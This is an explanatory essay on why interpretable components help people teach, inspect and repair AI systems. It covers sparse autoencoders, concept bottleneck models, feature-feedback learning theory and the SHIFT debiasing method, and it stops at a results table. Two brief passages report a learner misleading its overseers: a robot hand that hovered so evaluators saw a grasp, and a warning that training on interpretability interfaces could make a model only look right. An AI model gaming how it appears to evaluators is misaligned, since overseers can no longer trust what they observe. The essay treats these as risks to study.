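# Why interpretability matters for AI systems: learning from feedback, checking values and replacing parts

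## Interpretable components and the three arguments for them

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at what it does. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. People want interpretability for many reasons, from safety to legal accountability, and three of these reasons concern the parts of a system. According to these arguments, people who understand the parts can teach the system more with the same effort, check that its objective is the one they intended, and repair or replace one part without remaking the whole.

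Programmers write an ordinary computer program as a collection of named functions, so an engineer who opens it finds interpretable components ready-made. A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, has no such ready-made components. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number (its activation) from the numbers in the layer before, using adjustable weights. Developers choose the layout of the layers and a score for good output. A training procedure then repeatedly nudges the weights to improve the score, which does not favour neurons that each stand for one thing a person could name. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

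Many neurons stand for several things. In ResNet50, a network that classifies images, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found a neuron that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these as typical. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons. This can work if only a few of the properties occur at any one time. Other neurons, sometimes in the same layer, have a single clear meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that they may represent the most frequent or important properties.

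### A delivery robot

An imaginary robot that carries parcels along pavements makes the terms easier to pin down. It has three parts. The perception part, itself a neural network, takes in camera images and puts out a short list of named numbers: the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the minutes the delivery has taken, the metres of lawn the robot has crossed. The reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, multiplies each of these named features by a weight and adds up the results:

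R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each f is a feature, and each w sets how much that feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. The planner goes through the robot's possible movements, predicts the features each would produce, and picks the movement with the highest predicted score.

The developers could instead have trained one large network to turn camera images directly into wheel commands. That network would be a policy, the trained rule a system uses to choose its actions, and it might deliver parcels just as well. But no number in it would be labelled "distance to pedestrians", so the developers would have to rely on behavioural tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, to judge its safety.

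### Components, labels and features

A component is any part of a system that someone can single out and study, such as the robot's perception part or a single neuron. A label is a description of the component in human terms, such as "distance to pedestrians". The label is faithful if it correctly predicts when the component is active and what changes when someone alters the component. A component is interpretable if people can give it a faithful label. The label "distance to pedestrians" passes both tests if the robot's distance reading falls as a person approaches and the robot slows down when an engineer lowers the reading by hand. It fails the first test if the reading also falls in front of lamp posts, and the second if the robot continues at full speed however the engineer changes the reading.

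Sharkey and colleagues describe the same order of work for neural networks: split the network into components, describe what each one does, and then test the description. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) insist on the testing and want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Even a good label leaves out some of what a component detects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, which seemed to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they detected. Some familiar sights have no good short name. The paper's example is the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines a concept as any coherent,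 reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people have a word for it. By that definition, a network could have good components but very few interpretable ones.

A feature is a property that a system represents. In the robot's reward function, a feature is a named number. In a neural network, it is usually a direction in the internal activations. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, x. A direction d is another such list, and the dot product x · d (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the feature is present. For a feature such as "wet road", d might have small non-zero entries for hundreds of neurons. A neuron with one meaning is the special case in which d has a single non-zero entry. At most n directions in such a layer can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. This allows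 superposition, in which the layer represents more than n features with some interference between them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations. To test whether the robot's perception network represents rain, they would record its activations on images they had already sorted into wet and dry, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain information about rain. This doesn't show that the network uses that information, because probes, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, detect correlations. Researchers also have to think of a property before they can train a probe for it.

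With a sparse autoencoder nobody has to. This tool rewrites a network's activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. It is a small network of two layers. The encoder turns x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the corresponding dictionary directions, each scaled by its strength. A common training objective is to minimise

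‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. For the layer with the lipstick-and-boar neuron, a successful autoencoder would give one feature for lipstick and another for wild boars. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Bricken and colleagues obtained over 4,000 features from a single layer of 512 neurons, and Templeton and colleagues later extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The features arrive without names. People, or other AI systems, look at the inputs that activate each one and propose a label, which then needs the same two tests as the robot's distance reading.

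### Following the whole, reading the parts, explaining the answer

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several ways of understanding a model. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than its type, so, as Lipton notes, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For instance, one node in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Post-hoc explanation accounts for an output after the fact, with a sentence, a heat map or a similar past case, without showing how the model produced it. Algorithmic transparency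 concerns the training procedure, such as a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. Such a proof may reassure an engineer who has to retrain the model, but it doesn't explain what any part of the model means.

Teaching, checking and repair all require decomposability. A passer-by who wants to tell the robot that it came too close has to know that distance to pedestrians is one of its features, but not how the perception part calculates it. An inspector has to be able to read the weights in the reward function, and a mechanic has to be able to replace a perception part that misjudges distances at night. Simulatability would also be enough, since, as the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) observes, a model that a person can simulate is also decomposable, but no useful robot is small enough for a person to simulate. Post-hoc explanation is not enough, because an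 inspector who hears that the robot swerved because the scene resembled one from its training learns about that one swerve but still has no part to correct, read or replace. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) also worry that explaining a complex model with a simpler one may hide details that matter, because the explanation differs from how the system actually operates.

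Weld and Bansal also describe a medical case in which decomposability helped. Caruana and colleagues had modeled a pneumonia patient's risk of dying as a sum of 56 terms, each showing the contribution of one feature or a pair of features. Few doctors could keep 56 terms in mind, but they can read any one of them. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, apparently because asthma patients in the data typically got prompt, aggressive treatment and so did better. The model was therefore highly accurate on test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. An expert can set that one term to zero. As an alternative, Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient and then retraining the model.

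Their criterion for an intelligible model fits the case well. A person should be able to predict how changing a feature will change the output, and to modify that response reliably. This is stricter than having an intuitive story about each part. Lipton warns that the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Reading that weight as the vaccine's effect is intuitive but wrong.

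Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call the ability to predict a model's outputs essential but insufficient, because a person may have it and still misunderstand the model's internal behaviour. Nor can anyone verify this ability by checking every possible input, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰.

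### Goals that nobody has fully written down

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, and give two possible reasons: mistakes have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated it in practice well enough to trust the system even though it is imperfect. They claim that interpretability becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that what the system optimises or what its evaluators measure leaves out something people care about. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as they do when estimating a missile's position. A clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment has an incomplete objective, and error bars won't show what is missing.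 The robot's objective is also incomplete if the robot terrifies every dog on its route and its reward function has no feature for dogs.

Lipton reached a similar view after surveying the literature. He found that people ask for interpretations when the formal objective doesn't capture everything that matters in the real world. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to optimise. Neither paper tests the claim by experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one of the ways to make such gaps visible, and they note that where researchers had formalised the missing criterion, as in some work on privacy and fairness, the field advanced without interpretability. The claim also supports some of the three arguments more than others. It is the main reason for inspecting an objective, but repair would be useful even for a robot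 whose objective was complete, because cameras wear out and cities move their kerbs.

### Readable from the start or read afterwards

Developers can build a system out of interpretable components, as with the robot's reward function and the pneumonia model. Another example is a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Developers can also train an ordinary network and then search it for interpretable parts, using probes if they have a concept in mind and sparse autoencoders if they don't.

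Both routes have drawbacks. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train networks directly for interpretable activations had not performed competitively by early 2025, and that superposition returned anyway. Searching for components after training leaves the network's performance unchanged, but it misses some of what the network relies on. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the model's text prediction fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

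One machine can also combine the two routes. The robot's perception part has a readable output and an unreadable interior. The mechanic can treat it as one interpretable component, but that isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know why it confuses lamp posts with people.

### Teaching, checking, repair

The three arguments come from separate writings, and the case for interpretability can be divided in other ways. Lee and colleagues, for instance, distinguish between fixing the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detecting faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs, and predicting problems before they arise.

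The argument from teaching is that people can teach a system more with the same effort if they can comment on its named components. A bad rating for a delivery doesn't show whether the customer minded the delay, the lawn or the near miss with a neighbour, but a comment on a named component does. The argument depends on the doubtful premise that the label means to the teacher what the component actually tracks. Weld and Bansal make a version of this argument for household robots, whose owners could give better instructions if they understood why the robot had misbehaved. Olah and colleagues proposed that people give feedback on a model's decision process as well as on its decisions.

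The argument from checking is that people who can read an objective term by term can compare it with what they meant, even for situations that no test has covered. They can then catch a wrong objective before it does damage. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan (2020) hopes that such understanding will filter out dangerous systems before deployment. The argument assumes that only the readable terms determine the system's behavior. If the planner also contains a learned shortcut that nobody has read, the robot can misbehave even though its reward function passed inspection.

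Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) remark that when an audit finds a misaligned model, the only next step is to train another and hope. The argument from repair is that engineers have another option if they can trace the fault to a module, because they can correct or replace that module and keep everything else. A module is a part whose components interact strongly with each other but only weakly, and through a known interface, with the rest of the system. The doubtful premise is that the rest of the system stays as it was. In *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, Burges and colleagues (2016) want modular systems in which people can correct errors without introducing new ones. They regard interpretability as a desirable step towards such systems, though perhaps not a necessary one.

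## How interpretable concepts let people teach a learner more

A learner gets little information from a verdict alone. A customer who gives a delivery robot a bad rating usually knows why, but the rating doesn't include the reason. If the robot has a component that represents that reason, it can change only how much that component counts, so it learns more from each answer.

People often volunteer such reasons. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, imagine a viewer whose electronic assistant asks whether they liked a film. The viewer says yes and adds that they really like John Hurt. The remark takes no extra effort, and it may help far more than the yes in choosing the next film. Similarly, *A Base Camp for Scaling AI* points out that people who label what a speaker wants can also explain why they read a sentence that way and why another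 sentence is ambiguous, and that training on labels alone ignores these explanations. But the argument also depends on the stated reasons being true and on the learner having a component that matches them.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose the robot's reward function has eight features, one of which has the wrong weight, and each is equally likely to be the one at fault. Information theory measures answers in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A yes/no answer gives at most 1 bit, and gives that much only if the question splits the eight features in half, as in "Was it one of these four?" An answer that names the feature gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A bare complaint may give no information about which weight is wrong, because if customers would have complained about any of the eight faults, all eight remain equally likely.

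People also get things wrong. If a yes/no answer is right 80% of the time, it is worth

1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the doubt about whether the answer is right. If people name the right feature 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other seven, a named feature is worth

3 − H(0.8) − 0.2 log₂ 7 ≈ 1.72 bits

The last term is there because a wrong answer doesn't show which of the other seven is at fault. Errors therefore increase naming's advantage from three times to about six. To collect three bits, the robot needs at least eleven unreliable yes/no answers but may need only two unreliable namings.

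Naming a cause is harder than answering yes or no, so assuming 80% accuracy for both may be too generous. But people would have to name the right feature only about 37% of the time to be as informative as yes/no answers that are right 80% of the time. Shared errors are more dangerous than scattered ones, because if most customers blame the delay whatever happened, further answers only make the robot more confident in the wrong feature. The calculation also assumes that one of the eight features is at fault, so it doesn't apply if, for example, the problem is that the robot frightens dogs and it has no feature for them.

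### A teacher who cannot see the learner's features

Mathematicians who study teaching ask how few labelled examples a helpful teacher needs. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that rules out every rule the learner might adopt except the right one. If a robot has to learn the distance below which pedestrians feel crowded, two examples are enough, one just below the cut-off and one just above it, however many distances are possible. But this works only if the teacher knows that the robot is looking for a cut-off on distance.

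*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how many more examples a teacher can need without knowing which feature a learner uses. In one of its constructions, the examples have k features, and the learner uses a cut-off on just one of them. Positive example number i has the value 1 on feature i and values of at least 2 on every other feature, and the negative examples are mirror images of the positive ones. A teacher who knows which feature the learner uses needs 2 examples, but one who doesn't know and cannot watch the learner has to label all 2k, which is 16 when there are eight features. If the teacher leaves out positive example i, a learner that uses feature i can set its cut-off at 1.5, agree with every label it has seen, and still get that example wrong.

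The teacher can win most of this back by interacting with the learner. In their protocol, the learner hands over its current rule after each lesson. The teacher can't look inside the rule but can test it, much as a schoolteacher sets a quiz. Every possible example starts with a small weight and a random threshold. The teacher doubles the weights of the examples that the learner gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1, and an example becomes part of the next lesson when its weight passes its threshold. The teacher is therefore most likely to pick examples that the learner keeps getting wrong. If t is the size of the smallest teaching set, |X| the number of possible examples and |H| the number of rules the learner might adopt, the teacher needs on the order of

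t · log |X| · log |H|

examples. For instance, on an artificial dataset of 4,000 points in two moon-shaped clusters, the procedure picked 19 points in five batches and brought the learner to within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached on the full data.

Seeing the learner's features could still spare the teacher many quizzes, even though the teacher does nearly as well without seeing them. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner's rules may have to test or teach every example, and they consider their procedure better suited to teaching machines than people. They don't study learners whose features people can read, but their construction suggests that a person who could see which feature the learner uses could give it two examples and skip the quizzes.

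Sharing features with the learner matters even when the teacher knows a lot else about it. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a teacher and a learner that represent the same examples with different features. The teacher also has to examine the learner to estimate its state, and can then provably teach it faster than it would learn on its own. A later talk (hosted by SlidesLive, 2020) covers learners that can't represent the right rule at all, like the robot without a feature for dogs, so the teacher can aim only for the best available approximation.

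### Feedback that names a feature

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues let a teacher give one reason along with the correct label, and they prove how much the reason helps. Suppose the learner sees a seahorse and guesses that it is a mammal because it resembles a horse, which the learner has already seen. The teacher answers that the seahorse is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water. This feature need only separate some group of fish that includes seahorses from some group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

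The theorem assumes that the animals fall into m groups, that all members of a group belong to the same class, and that any two groups from different classes can be separated by a single feature. The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around an animal it has seen. If a rule gives a wrong answer, the learner adds a condition to it, so that the rule built around the horse now applies only to animals that don't live in water. If no rule fits and the default guess is wrong, the learner starts a new rule with one condition.

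Every mistake therefore adds exactly one condition. The list never has more than m rules, because the learner starts a new rule only when an animal comes from a group that has none. No rule has more than m conditions, because each new condition permanently excludes at least one more group. So the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, which may be infinite. The result covers any set of classes that a decision tree with m leaves can describe. It also covers certain rules of the form "this and this, or that and that", a form that is computationally intractable to learn in general from labels alone. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later proved that no algorithm can improve on the order of m². But a teacher who reuses a small set of k features can lower the limit to km.

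A learner can make far fewer mistakes when the teacher names features as well as giving labels. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) describes a problem in which each example is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one unknown position. An adversary who gives only labels can force the learner to make a mistake on every round indefinitely. With feature feedback, the learner makes at most one mistake. It answers 0, citing the string of all zeros, until it is wrong. The feature that the teacher then names is the rule that determines the label.

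In the original demonstration, the learner had to sort 101 animals into seven classes using 21 yes/no features. In one run, it made 14 mistakes before settling on a correct set of rules. The teacher was a program that picked a separating feature at random, so the run doesn't show how well people would teach. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues expect that a human teacher might choose more wisely.

A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, worried that the method "seems to shift the entire effort" of building the model to the user. The zoo run partly supports this, because its final rules contain 14 conditions, one from each of the teacher's corrections. But the teacher doesn't have to design the rules, and saying how a seahorse differs from a horse is much easier than defining a fish.

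### What a wrong reason costs

The guarantee of m² mistakes assumes that teachers never err. Dasgupta and Sabato allow up to k exceptions, such as penguins and platypuses, for which the teacher's answers don't fit the groups. Their learner waits until it has heard the same feature more than s times before it adds a condition, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could prompt the same misleading feature, and it deletes rules that grow suspiciously long. It makes at most

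(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. For ten groups and a perfect teacher this comes to 110. Five exceptions raise it to 375 if no two of them mislead the learner in the same way, and to 915 if all five do. These are ceilings and not forecasts, but they give a rough price for the shared habit of blaming the delay.

Bar Oz and colleagues found that wrong reasons can cause far more mistakes than wrong labels. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner makes, in the worst case, with a perfect teacher. When a learner receives only labels, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of kd. With feature feedback, k bad rounds can raise the total to as much as (k + 1)d + k, and for some problems no learner can do much better. If d and k are both 10, the total can reach 120, and in the hardest problems the learner can't expect fewer than 98.

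Those problems work like a secret split into d pieces. The learner can work out the rule from any d pieces but learns nothing about it from d − 1, so a single bad round can waste all the feedback that builds on it. A bad round may do less damage in ordinary teaching. For the model with m groups, a known algorithm makes on the order of m² + mk mistakes. Nobody has yet worked out which properties of a problem determine how much a teacher's errors set the learner back.

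In all these theorems the teacher and the learner share one set of features, and a named feature means the same to both. The designer of a real system has to arrange this. *A Base Camp for Scaling AI* did so by having the teacher write the features. A person who knew English but not machine learning could write language patterns, run them over labelled examples, look at the errors and adjust the patterns. On a thousand labelled utterances from conversations with Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, the resulting detector of an intention to buy did about as well as a standard machine-learning tool, and the whole editable model fitted on one page. This is good evidence that reasons can replace a good deal of statistical training on one narrow task, but not much evidence about tasks such as recognising pedestrians, for which nobody can write the patterns down.

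Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to explain in a sentence why they had given an example its label. A parser turned each explanation into a small rule that could label other examples, and an ordinary classifier then trained on the combined output of these rules. The rules can be rough because the classifier draws on many of them. People who wrote explanations trained comparable classifiers in much less time than people who gave only labels.

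### Networks that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model builds the shared features into a neural network. Its first stage predicts the named concepts, and its second stage takes only those predictions as input. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the design on two tasks. Models for knee x-rays predicted ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Models for bird photographs predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then one of 200 species.

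Koh and colleagues trained the stages in three ways. An independent model learns the second stage from the true concepts. A sequential model learns it from the first stage's predictions. A joint model trains both stages together and minimises

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

so that a small λ lets the network bend the concepts to suit the answer. The bottleneck cost little accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of a standard network. On the birds, the standard network misidentified 17.5%, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

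The concepts also reduced the number of x-rays needed. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model performed as well as the standard network did with all of it. But each of its x-rays needed eleven human judgements (ten concept values and a grade) instead of one, so it used about 2.75 times as many judgements in total. This can still be worthwhile because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a new x-ray may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at one can add a few notes with little extra effort. On the birds, concepts did not reduce the data needed by a comparable amount.

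The labels did teach the networks to rely less on the background, even though no label mentioned it. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. Many species share a given wing colour, so a network that has to recognise that colour sees it against many backgrounds and has less reason to rely on any one of them.

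Building the concepts in from the start helps. When Koh and colleagues instead trained probes to find the same concepts inside the standard network, the probes' average error on the bird attributes was 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, they wouldn't have known how to change the network's representation of one concept without changing the others.

### Correcting a concept

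In a bottleneck model, that change is easy. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the predicted value, and the second stage will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, partly because the simulation chose the groups at random.

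No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in these simulations. The bird results are also optimistic because the dataset's noisy attributes had been smoothed so that all birds of a species shared the same values. The simulations show that the second stage can use a person's knowledge, but a correction of this kind fixes only one prediction. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the next patient with the same flaw on the image gets the same wrong grade. For the learner to keep what it was taught, somebody also has to use the correction to retrain the first stage.

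More recent models show the same benefit on a larger scale and show its side effects more clearly. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the score of every concept that the dataset marks as visible in an image and then recomputes the answer. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. The correction fixed 60.67% of the errors on birds but also made 9.92% of the right answers wrong. Across the whole bird test set, it fixed about 14% of the answers and spoiled nearly 8%. It therefore added roughly one mistake for every two it removed, although a user would not expect a truthful correction to make an answer worse.

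Someone also has to decide which concept to ask about. The x-ray simulation used the same order for every patient. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the field lacks a principled way to choose. The choice matters because a badly chosen question can use up the person's time and give the model almost no information. The same is true of choosing which four features to include in the robot's yes/no question.

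### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept leakage is one known reason why true corrections can do harm. A network may score "white wing" at 0.93 for white-winged birds over the sea and at 0.88 for those over land. Both scores amount to a yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell sea from land, which helps it predict the species. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) drew attention to such extra information in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The label "white wing" then doesn't fully describe what the score encodes. When a person replaces 0.93 with 1, the second stage loses information it was using.

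In a result that fits this account, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, a setting that only weakly pushed its concepts to match their names. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct values slightly increased its error. The independent model did a little worse than the others without help but best when the experimenters corrected all ten concepts, because its second stage had learned from true values. However, the accuracy of the concepts doesn't fully explain how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues swapped the second stage for a simpler, linear one, the corrections helped less, though the concepts were as accurate as before, and they could not explain why.

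*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to reduce leakage during training by penalizing the information that the concept scores carry over from the image. In simulated corrections, the models' accuracy rose with each additional group of concepts corrected, as we would expect if the second stage relied on little besides the concepts. The paper presents this as a sign that little leakage remains. The result is encouraging, but the corrections came from the dataset, so the test leaves out the mistakes that people would make.

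We should also expect leakage when the list of concepts is too short. If the robot's designers left dogs off the list, a network trained to predict complaints will tend to encode information about dogs in some other concept's score. Designers can instead add an explicit side channel from the image straight to the answer. This may restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then change one concept cleanly, because the side channel may carry the same concept. If a passer-by corrects the distance reading, the robot might keep acting on a second estimate of distance that no one can see.

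A longer list of concepts takes more work to label. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* surveys one way to reduce this work, which is to let language models propose and refine the concepts. This saves human effort, but the initial concepts are then a model's prediction of what people would find meaningful. In some settings, labelling takes almost no human effort. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) trained a network to predict where players would head next in a simulated rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. They aligned one layer of the network with human-readable reasons for a player's choice, and could take the labels for some reasons directly from the recorded games. With 75 recordings of human players, they found that the alignment could improve predictions "under the right conditions". The general evidence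 on concepts and accuracy also suggests that any improvement depends on the conditions.

### Asking a robot's users which feature mattered

The delivery robot avoids some of these troubles, because its reward function already consists of named features and a correction to a weight lasts. Engineers often learn such weights from comparisons. The robot shows a customer two deliveries, A and B, and the customer picks one. Suppose A took 4 minutes longer than B, crossed 12 fewer metres of lawn and passed half a metre closer to a pedestrian. If the customer prefers A, the robot learns only that

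4w_delay − 12w_lawn − 0.5w_distance > 0

Many different weights satisfy this inequality, including some that reward the robot for being late. Suppose the robot also asks which difference mattered most, and the customer says the lawn. Then −12w_lawn is the largest of the three terms. Since the terms add up to more than zero, the largest must be positive, so the weight on lawn must be negative. The answer also limits how much the other two features can matter compared with the lawn. With eight features, one such answer adds seven inequalities to the one from the comparison.

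Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, proposed questions of this kind for robots and a method for choosing the most informative next question. They tested the questions in simulation and with real users, and found that comparisons with feature questions yielded information faster than comparisons alone. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, added the idea, from the study of conversation, that what people choose to mention is a clue to what they care about. Their learners needed fewer comparisons than learners that saw only which example people preferred, and a behavioural experiment in which people foraged for mushrooms supported the approach.

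The pragmatic step helps the robot learn from short answers, but it can also lead the robot to a wrong conclusion. A customer may mention only the lawn because they were watching the lawn, and the robot could take their silence about pedestrians as a sign that pedestrians don't matter. Feature questions also work only for features that the designers listed before they met the customer.

### Evaluators who misjudge what happened

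People can have good reasons for their feedback and still mislead a learner if they are mistaken about the facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from their angle.

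Lang and Forré propose to credit praise to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe each piece of behaviour by a list of features, and give each feature ω a value R(ω) that reflects how much the person likes it. The true worth of the behaviour is

G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how strongly the feature is really present. The person's feedback is instead

G_O = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

where ε(ω) is how strongly the person believes it to be present. Take the features "grasps the ball" and "hovers in front of the ball". The robot hovered, so λ is (0, 1), but the evaluator saw a grasp, so ε is (1, 0). A learner that matches the praise to λ will conclude that people like hovering. One that knows ε will conclude, correctly, that they like grasping.

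Knowing what the evaluators believe is not always enough to recover their values. Suppose people judge the delivery robot through a doorbell camera that never shows the lawn, and always assume it stayed on the path. Then ε is zero for the lawn in every video, so the feedback is the same whatever they think of robots on grass, and no analysis can recover that value. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs, taken over everything they observe, span all the combinations of features that can occur. For the robot, this means an evaluator has to see the lawn at least some of the time.

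Feedback that names a reason may expose an evaluator's mistake that a thumbs-up would hide. If the evaluator says "good, it grasped the ball" when it hasn't, a robot with a working touch sensor could detect the conflict. The calculation in bits leaves out this advantage of feature feedback, which depends on the robot reading the feature correctly. If the sensor is wrong in the same way as the evaluator, the extra detail only makes the error more specific.

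The theory makes strong assumptions, namely that the evaluators' features and beliefs are known and that their feedback comes as exact numbers. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, but they prove that a substitute list is enough if it can express every value and judgement that the true list allows. They suggest deriving such a list from large pretrained models, whose internal activations sparse autoencoders can already translate into features that people recognise. They do not test this experimentally.

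## Training language models with feedback on their internal features

The delivery robot's designers gave it a feature for lawns, so a customer can tell it that the lawn mattered. A language model's designers don't specify its features in this way, but researchers can search its activations for features after training. People could then give the model feedback on its decision process, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed. Feedback on outputs alone can miss faults. A model may discriminate too subtly for an evaluator to find anything definite to criticise, or it may make decisions in a bad way that does no harm in any situation that comes up during training.

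*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of Olah's thinking, compares this kind of training to asking students to show their work. But students can write down steps that have little to do with how they got the answer. Olah and colleagues warned of a similar problem: training would push the model to look right in the interface, and people might be fooled. They also noted that nearly all their techniques are differentiable, so a training procedure can work backwards through them and adjust the model until it looks better in the interface. This is the most direct way to carry out their proposal, but probably also the riskiest.

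### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Sometimes the labels in a training set can't show what people want, however many there are. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created an extreme case by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every label right using gender alone. Theirs relied heavily on gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in both professions, it gave the right profession for 61.9% of people, while its answers matched their gender 87.4% of the time.

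Their remedy, SHIFT, starts by using sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations of Pythia-70M, the small language model underneath the classifier, as features. The researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's success on the training data. If a is the strength of a feature and m is the classifier's error, the contribution is the change in m when a drops to zero:

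effect = m(a = 0) − m(a)

An exact measurement would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers approximated it from the slope of m at ten points between the two values of a. This left 67 features that mattered. For each one, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly, looked at which words changed most in probability when they removed it, and judged whether it was relevant to the task. They rejected 55 features, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same one-sided data.

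| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

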